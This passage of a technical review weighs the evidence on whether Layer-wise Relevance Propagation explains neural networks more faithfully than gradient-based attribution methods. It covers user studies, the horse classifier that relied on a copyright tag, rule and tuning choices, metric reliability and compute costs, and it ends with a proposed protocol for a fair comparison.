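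Heatmaps can also suggest that a network relies on a shortcut it actually ignores. On X-rays of hands, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag. The structural similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.65 to 0.81 for a network that relied on the tag, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for one that ignored it. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so these results don't cover LRP either. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and argues that some may reveal an unknown shortcut after all.

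Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) included LRP in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They trained two versions of VGG-16 on photographs. For the first, only certain classes had a thick black border, so the network learned to use it. For the second, every class had the border, so it didn't help the network tell them apart. Cropping the border lowered the predicted class's score by an average of 31% in the first network and 0.3% in the second.

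Each of 125 participants saw 14 explanations from a single method, half from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. LRP used the ε rule in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the input. The flat rule spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over the pixels that feed it. The researchers' own method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), splits LRP's result into a separate heatmap for each of the most relevant channels in one layer. Each heatmap comes with example photographs in which that channel was important and a short text label.

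| Method | Accuracy | Participants' confidence | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. LRP scores 4.9 points higher than Integrated Gradients, a difference of less than one image out of 14, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. LRP scores 7.1 points lower than Grad-CAM, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points. With 25 people per method, the study therefore shows no reliable difference between LRP and either gradient method.

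The study supports the critics' worry about persuasion. Participants rated LRP's heatmaps the clearest of all but answered 57% of the questions correctly when using them. The worry applies at least as much to Integrated Gradients, whose users were the most confident but did no better than chance. Among the four ordinary attribution methods, Grad-CAM got the lowest ratings for confidence and clarity but the highest accuracy.

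CRP's result suggests that the propagation rules weren't the main obstacle for LRP's users, since CRP relies on the same kind of propagation. CRP's users could also see what kind of feature the network had responded to, which Colin and colleagues thought heatmaps lacked. But some of the gain may have come from the text labels, which the researchers generated automatically and edited by hand where they thought it necessary.

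Achtibat and colleagues noticed that LRP and Grad-CAM sometimes assigned high relevance to the border even for the network that did not use it. For LRP, the z+ rule may be partly responsible, since it can assign relevance to a feature whose effects cancel out in later layers. The participants also knew which artefact to look for, so the task was easier than finding an unknown shortcut.

These five experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and all used image classifiers, so they can't show how well people interpret LRP scores for words in a language model.

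### File size as a stand-in for readability

To avoid the cost of a user study, Samek and colleagues used file size to judge how easy heatmaps are to read, treating smaller files as easier. On VGG-16, the LRP heatmap files were about a third the size of the Integrated Gradients files. The researchers called the Integrated Gradients heatmaps overwhelming for a person.

File size depends only on the picture, so it can't be used to test faithfulness, and the researchers treat the two separately. Occlusion produced the smallest files, partly because the researchers moved a 32 × 32 patch across the image in steps of 16 pixels. Smaller steps would have given a more detailed map and probably a larger file.

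Its record as a measure of readability is mixed. Colin and colleagues also used JPEG compression, and found that simpler heatmaps were more useful in the husky task but saw no clear relation for leaves. In the border study, participants rated LRP and Integrated Gradients almost equally clear, despite the threefold difference in file size that Samek and colleagues had measured on the same type of network. They rated Grad-CAM's coarse maps as less clear than either. (Each person saw only one method, so nobody compared them side by side.)

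### The horse classifier

The best argument that people can learn from LRP is a real case, the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) named this kind of failure after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

The classifier was a Fisher vector model rather than a deep network. This kind of model summarizes how small patches of an image differ from typical patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Its test results did not reveal a problem. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reports an average precision of 80.5% on horses, compared with 81.6% for a deep network, even though the Fisher vector model was 12 points behind over all 20 classes.

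LRP heatmaps raised the suspicion that the Fisher vector model was relying on a source tag to recognize horses. For the same photographs, the deep network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were concentrated in the lower left corner, where there was a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then inspected the collection of 9,963 images and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs.

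Two interventions confirmed the suspicion. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's horse score and left the deep network's score almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse". The heatmap alone couldn't have shown that the model relied on the tag, because an attribution method might highlight a tag merely for its sharp edges. The interventions would have been just as convincing if the suspicion hadn't come from a heatmap.

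The case shows that people can use an LRP heatmap to find a real fault that years of accuracy scores had not revealed. It isn't evidence that LRP beats gradient methods on deep networks, because the comparison was between two classifiers, not two attribution methods, and the gradient shattering seen in deep networks doesn't apply to a Fisher vector model. Occlusion would probably have found the tag too, since it measures the effect of removing part of an image.

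A heatmap can also make a feature look more important than an intervention shows it to be. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe in which the attribution for a VGG-16 highlighted a watermark. They switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another. They found that the watermark helped the network, but that the network could still recognise the safe by other features.

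Lapuschkin and colleagues also report a fault in their deep network that people missed when reading the LRP heatmaps one at a time. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network learned to use it as a clue. The researchers looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity and the aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct clusters. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

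Successful cases also don't show how many searches found nothing or followed a false lead. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to expose a fault like reliance on the copyright tag, but that image must have the tag. With tags on a fifth of the horse photographs, someone who checks ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. If the tag were on 1% of them, the chance would be about 10%, and the heatmaps for the untagged photographs would look normal. Some shortcuts are hard to see even when they are present. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, none of the attribution methods reliably exposed the blurred background, although the researchers knew where to look.

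## What a fair comparison requires

Two research groups can compare LRP with Integrated Gradients on the same network, make no mistakes, and still reach opposite conclusions. The cause is often a choice that neither group counts as part of the result, such as which LRP rule they used in each layer or how many settings they tried before reporting one.

### How much the LRP rules matter

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, measured how far LRP's score depends on its rules. They used VGG-16 and CaffeNet, a shallower image network. Their score is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box around the object, adjusted for the size of the box:

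$$\mu_w=\frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{total}}}\cdot\frac{S_{\text{total}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $R$ stands for relevance and $S$ for area in pixels. A heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly over the image scores 1.

| Rules | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| z+ in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| LRP-ε on top, z+ in the convolutional layers | 2.66 | 1.70 |
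| LRP-ε on top, α2β1 below, flat rule at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |

The top row also gives the result for Gradient×Input, because LRP-0 matches it on ReLU networks. A comparison of only z+ and Gradient×Input would have clearly favored Gradient×Input on CaffeNet and the LRP rule z+ on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on the deeper network to gradient shattering, but the photographs also differ. Many PASCAL VOC images contain several kinds of object, and z+ tends to highlight all of them.

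These scores measure localization. The researchers found that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background, so the box is a sensible target, but this doesn't establish how much of the relevance should fall inside it.

### Merging batch normalization

After training, a batch normalization layer only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so software can merge it into a neighbouring layer. Gradient methods give the same heatmap whether or not the layer is merged, but LRP may give different ones.

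Suppose a layer computes $u=x_1-2x_2$, batch normalization multiplies $u$ by −1, and a ReLU follows. For the input (1, 1), $u$ is −1 and the output is 1. If batch normalization is merged into the layer, the layer computes $-x_1+2x_2$, and z+ gives all the relevance to $x_2$, the input that raises the output. If the two stay separate and the relevance passes through batch normalization unchanged, z+ gives it all to $x_1$, which lowers the output, because only $x_1$ contributes positively to $u$.

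Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured the effect on four networks with a removal test that blurs regions of the image. Higher scores are better:

| Network | LRP-ε with z+, unmerged → merged | α2β1, unmerged → merged |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
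| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

Merging raised the score on DenseNet-121 from 0.15 to 0.31 when every layer used z+. A benchmark that skips this step can make LRP look much worse on that network than it is. On EfficientNet-B0, merging lowered the score of α2β1 by almost a third, so it doesn't always help.

Pahde and colleagues then searched for the best γ on VGG-13, a slightly smaller version of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups and tried six values of γ in each, giving 1,296 combinations. They tested each combination with and without merging, for a total of 2,592 settings. Each metric favoured a different combination. Stability under noise depended mainly on γ in the lowest layers, while sensitivity to the chosen class depended mostly on γ in the layers that make the final classification. They didn't score any gradient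 methods, so the search can't show how many combinations would have beaten one.

### Tuning on the reported metric

A researcher who tries many LRP rules and reports the best score gives LRP two advantages over a gradient method left at its defaults. First, the winning setting may have happened to suit the test images, an advantage that testing on new images removes. Second, a wider search finds settings that really do score better on that metric, and this advantage remains on new images.

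Tuning can raise a method's score a lot. Suppose the true scores of different settings are independent and normally distributed. The best of 4 settings will then be about 1.0 standard deviations above the average, the best of 30 about 2.0, and the best of 672 about 3.1. The advantage is usually smaller in practice because real settings resemble each other, but it still favours the method with more settings to try, which is usually LRP.

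Some studies clearly have this problem, such as the single-cell study that chose its LRP rules using the same removal test it reported. Arras and colleagues avoided part of the problem by tuning the gradient methods as well. If they had left Integrated Gradients at its usual baseline, LRP's lead over it on CLEVR-XAI would have looked four times as large.

LRP's flexibility is arguably a strength, since users can tune it too if they have a metric that tracks what they want to know about their own network. The comparison should then include the effort spent searching for good settings.

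### When the metrics disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the metrics used to evaluate saliency methods. They used one small CIFAR-10 network and four attribution methods, including Gradient×Input and deep Taylor decomposition (the source of the z+ rule), plus an edge detector as a control.

When the most relevant pixels were removed first, Gradient×Input scored best if the gaps were filled with the average colour, and DeepSHAP scored best if they were filled with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scoring best and Gradient×Input worst. The edge detector probably won because it gives low scores to large patches of plain colour, which the network hardly needs. If an edge detector can win on a metric, a good score on that metric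 is poor evidence for any method whose heatmaps also follow edges.

The researchers also asked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, with each image acting as a rater:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $D$ is the amount of disagreement. A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The highest value they found was 0.48, and 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable.

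Low agreement between images doesn't make an average wrong. If one method's advantage is a quarter of the standard deviation between images, it wins on only about 60% of them, yet over 10,000 images its average lead is 25 standard errors from zero. So a benchmark can establish that LRP is better on average and still be a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for a particular photograph. (Tomsett and colleagues present their results as a warning about what can happen, and don't claim that they hold for every network.)

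Reliability is also easier to check than validity, which is whether a metric measures what it should. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out that checking validity would require the correct explanations, which aren't known for ordinary networks. Their method, MetaQuantus, instead tests whether a metric's results barely change when the input or weights are altered slightly without affecting the prediction, and change a lot when the alterations are disruptive.

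Faithfulness metrics need testing because they can disagree. In the MetaQuantus paper's opening example, one metric ranked the plain gradient first among three methods and another ranked it last. MetaQuantus can rule out metrics, but it can't confirm that a metric measures faithfulness. Even the file size of a heatmap might pass both of its checks, because it could stay steady under slight noise and change when the weights become random.

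### Signs, scores and baselines

Features can be ranked by signed score to find what supports the output, or by absolute value to find what affects it. If three features score 3, −2 and 0.5, the one scoring −2 ranks last by signed score but second by absolute value. The choice matters little for z+, which gives few negative scores, but a great deal for Gradient×Input, whose score in the removal tests by Blücher and colleagues nearly quadrupled with absolute values.

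The test should also record the output that the attribution explains. If an attribution explains a logit, the raw score for a class, the test should measure changes in the logit rather than the probability. For example, if a network with two classes gives them logits of 10 and 0, the softmax function turns these into a probability of 0.99995 for the first class. If two features each contribute 5 to that class's logit, removing one lowers the probability by less than 0.01, and removing the other as well lowers it by another 0.49. A test on probabilities would therefore make whichever feature is removed first seem almost irrelevant. In the study by Tomsett and colleagues, which used probabilities, the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. Methods with negative scores did worse than random when the most negative pixels were removed first, but better than random on the 1,600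 images where confidence was 80% or lower.

### Compute

Samek and colleagues found LRP far faster than Integrated Gradients, but each Integrated Gradients explanation required 25 gradients. On VGG-16, their software computed 145 individual gradients or 204 LRP explanations per second. On ResNet-50, it computed about 218 gradients or 189 LRP explanations per second. One LRP pass therefore took about as long as one gradient.

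On transformers the gap is wider, as Lee and Millan Arias also found. In a 2026 study of ViT-B/16, described below, the plain gradient took 0.02 seconds per image, AttnLRP took 0.10, and SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies took 1.12. It would be fair to compare AttnLRP with an average of about five gradients, or SmoothGrad with AttnLRP averaged over about 11 noisy copies, since either pair would take about the same time. The study includes neither comparison.

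### A worked case from 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes through the network. One version of the game yields the gradient, and another yields the α–β rules of LRP. The theory gives no reason to prefer either version, and the paper states that this is true of its games in general. But its experiments are among the most careful comparisons of gradient and propagation-based methods.

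The researchers tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They used 50 images to choose settings and 565 others for the final results. For every method with adjustable settings, they chose settings once for localization and once for faithfulness, and reported both. They gave confidence intervals and corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

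The table shows the network's average logit for the correct class as the test removes the first 20% of pixels, starting with the most relevant. Lower values are better. Each adjustable method uses the settings chosen for faithfulness, except α2β1, whose settings stayed fixed.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 10.96 | 5.91 | 8.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.89 | 5.82 | 7.93 |
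| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.19 | 7.02 |
| α2β1, fixed settings | 9.49 | 4.71 | 6.97 |
| LRP-ε | 8.17 | 4.91 | 6.76 |
| LRP-γ | 7.89 | 4.43 | 6.40 |
| AttnLRP | – | – | 6.12 |

LRP-γ outperforms SmoothGrad, the best gradient method in this comparison, on all three networks. On VGG-16 the 95% intervals are 7.56 to 8.23 for LRP-γ and 8.85 to 9.63 for SmoothGrad, and on ResNet-50 they don't overlap either. AttnLRP still outperformed SmoothGrad when the researchers repeated the test on 2,743 samples from PASCAL VOC. This is good evidence for LRP, but the advantage depends on the rule. With fixed settings, α2β1 was no better than SmoothGrad on VGG-16 and about level with it on ViT-B/16.

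The search was less even than the procedure, because it tried three settings for SmoothGrad, four for Integrated Gradients and 15 or 30 for LRP-γ. The four for Integrated Gradients varied only the number of steps and kept a black baseline, although the choice of baseline mattered most on CLEVR-XAI. The search picked SmoothGrad's lowest noise level for VGG-16 and its highest for ViT-B/16, so better values may lie outside the range. The setting picked for LRP-γ on ViT-B/16 was also at the edge of its range. The test ranked all pixels by absolute value, removed them in only one order and filled them in only one way. It left out Gradient×Input and the repaired gradients that had matched AttnLRP on language models.

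The researchers report that tuning their own method improved one score but worsened another. The method generalizes α2β1 with an extra parameter that concentrates relevance on the strongest routes, and it had 672 settings on ViT-B/16. With the fixed settings of ordinary α2β1, 0.509 of the total score fell on the object, slightly less than SmoothGrad's 0.517. Tuning it for localization raised this share to 0.711, the best of any method, but worsened its removal score from 6.97 to 7.48, behind SmoothGrad's.

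They also tested whether their method's advantage depended on tuning it to the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, they kept the settings they had chosen on ImageNet but retuned every competing method. Their method still localized best, scoring 0.459 against 0.413 for the runner-up. The advantage is therefore real, but this test shows it only for localization.

When LRP-γ was tuned separately for localization and faithfulness, the γ chosen for localization was higher on all three networks (2 versus 0.1 on ViT-B/16). Choosing γ because the heatmap covers the object neatly may therefore reduce faithfulness.

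The same paper also runs a randomization test on LRP-γ, which earlier tests had not covered. After the researchers randomized nearly all the weights of VGG-16, the rank correlation between old and new heatmaps was 0.09 for LRP-γ, 0.08 for SmoothGrad and 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. On ViT-B/16, the correlations were 0.03, 0.01 and 0.27, and fixed α2β1 had the highest, at 0.45. By this measure, LRP-γ at the settings chosen for localization depends on the weights about as much as SmoothGrad does.

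### Who ran the studies

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people close to LRP. Wojciech Samek, a co-author of the original LRP paper, also co-wrote the studies by Kohlbrenner, Pahde and Hedström discussed in this section. He helped write Zennit, a popular program for running LRP, and Quantus, a popular program for scoring attributions. *Playing the Network Backward* used both programs and comes largely from the Berlin institutions where he works.

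None of this makes the results wrong. LRP's developers know how to set it up, and outsiders sometimes test a poor version, for instance with batch normalization left unmerged. But people put more effort into a method they know, and they notice its failures sooner, while they can still fix them. The same applies to researchers who promote a new gradient method and run LRP with the software's default settings.

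A result that goes against its authors' interest deserves extra weight. Edin and colleagues were promoting their own repaired gradient, but found that AttnLRP performed about as well. Kohlbrenner and colleagues published the table in which z+ performs worse than LRP-0.

Fuller reporting would help readers to judge. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They argue that every method rests on up to five mathematical choices, which studies should state:

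- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the actual input
- the distribution of any perturbations
- the rule for passing a quantity back through the network

The reference and the path matter most for Integrated Gradients, and the backward rule matters most for LRP. Sarpong and Commey add that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This claim goes too far when the user has a definite question, such as whether the network relies on a copyright tag, because an experiment can then show that one heatmap is wrong. A checklist can reveal that a comparison is unfair, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. For example, the searches in *Playing the Network Backward* were unequal, which readers can tell only because the paper lists every setting tried.

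### A protocol for testing the claim

The claim to test is that LRP explains networks more faithfully than gradient methods do, and that its advantage grows with depth. Here is one study that could settle this for image classifiers.

1. Train networks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers on the same images, with the same width and training procedure. Train one version of each with skip connections and one without, because skip connections reduce gradient shattering. Repeat each design from at least five random starts, and set aside any depth at which accuracy falls well short of the others.
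2. Choose the methods in advance. For LRP, include LRP-γ and the usual mixture of rules, with batch normalization both merged and unmerged. For gradients, include Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad, its squared variant and Integrated Gradients with several baselines, each with and without blurring. Run LRP-0 as a check on the software, since it should reproduce Gradient×Input. Add an edge detector and a random ranking as controls.
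3. Give both families the same number of settings to try. Let an LRP developer choose the settings for LRP and a supporter of gradient methods choose those for gradients. Tune on at least 500 images, separately for each test, and let a third party keep the test images until the settings are final. With only 50 tuning images, the error on an average score is more than three times as large.
4. Compare the methods at two budgets, measured in seconds per image on the same machine. The small budget is one LRP pass, or as many gradients as fit into the same time. The large one is 50 gradients, and LRP may use it to average over noisy copies.
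5. Run a test with a known answer. Put two objects in every image and add a small tag that predicts the label for half of the networks and is irrelevant for the rest. Confirm by adding and removing the tag that only the first half rely on it. Then score how well each method tells the two kinds of network apart, and whether its heatmap moves to the right object when the user asks about the other class.
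6. Run an intervention test. Use rendered scenes, so that software can replace one object with another and leave the rest of the picture natural. Record how the logit changes when one object is replaced and when two are replaced together, since single replacements miss redundant evidence. Correlate these changes with the summed scores of the replaced objects.

The same plan works for language models, with transformers of 6, 12, 24 and 48 layers, planted words instead of tags, and activation patching as the intervention. The gradient methods should then include a repaired gradient and the length of each word's gradient vector.

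The sample size for measuring the effect of depth is the number of trained networks. Testing one network on a thousand images gives a precise estimate for that network but almost no evidence about depth.

Before anyone looks at the test data, the researchers should publish which results would count against LRP. In the table, LRP's lead is its score minus that of the best gradient method, on a scale where a perfect method scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The threshold of 0.05 is a judgement about the smallest lead that would justify choosing rules for each layer.

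| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| At 64 layers, the lead is below 0.05 on either test | The claim that LRP is more faithful on deep networks fails |
| The lead does not grow from 8 to 64 layers | Depth is not the source of any advantage |
| The lead grows just as fast with skip connections as without | Gradient shattering does not explain the growth |
| Blurred or repaired gradients close the gap | The advantage comes from smoothing or repairs that gradient methods can use too |
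| LRP leads at the small budget but not at the large one | LRP is cheaper, but no more faithful than a gradient method given enough time |
| LRP's heatmap stays the same when the user asks about the other object | That set of rules cannot explain why the network chose a class |
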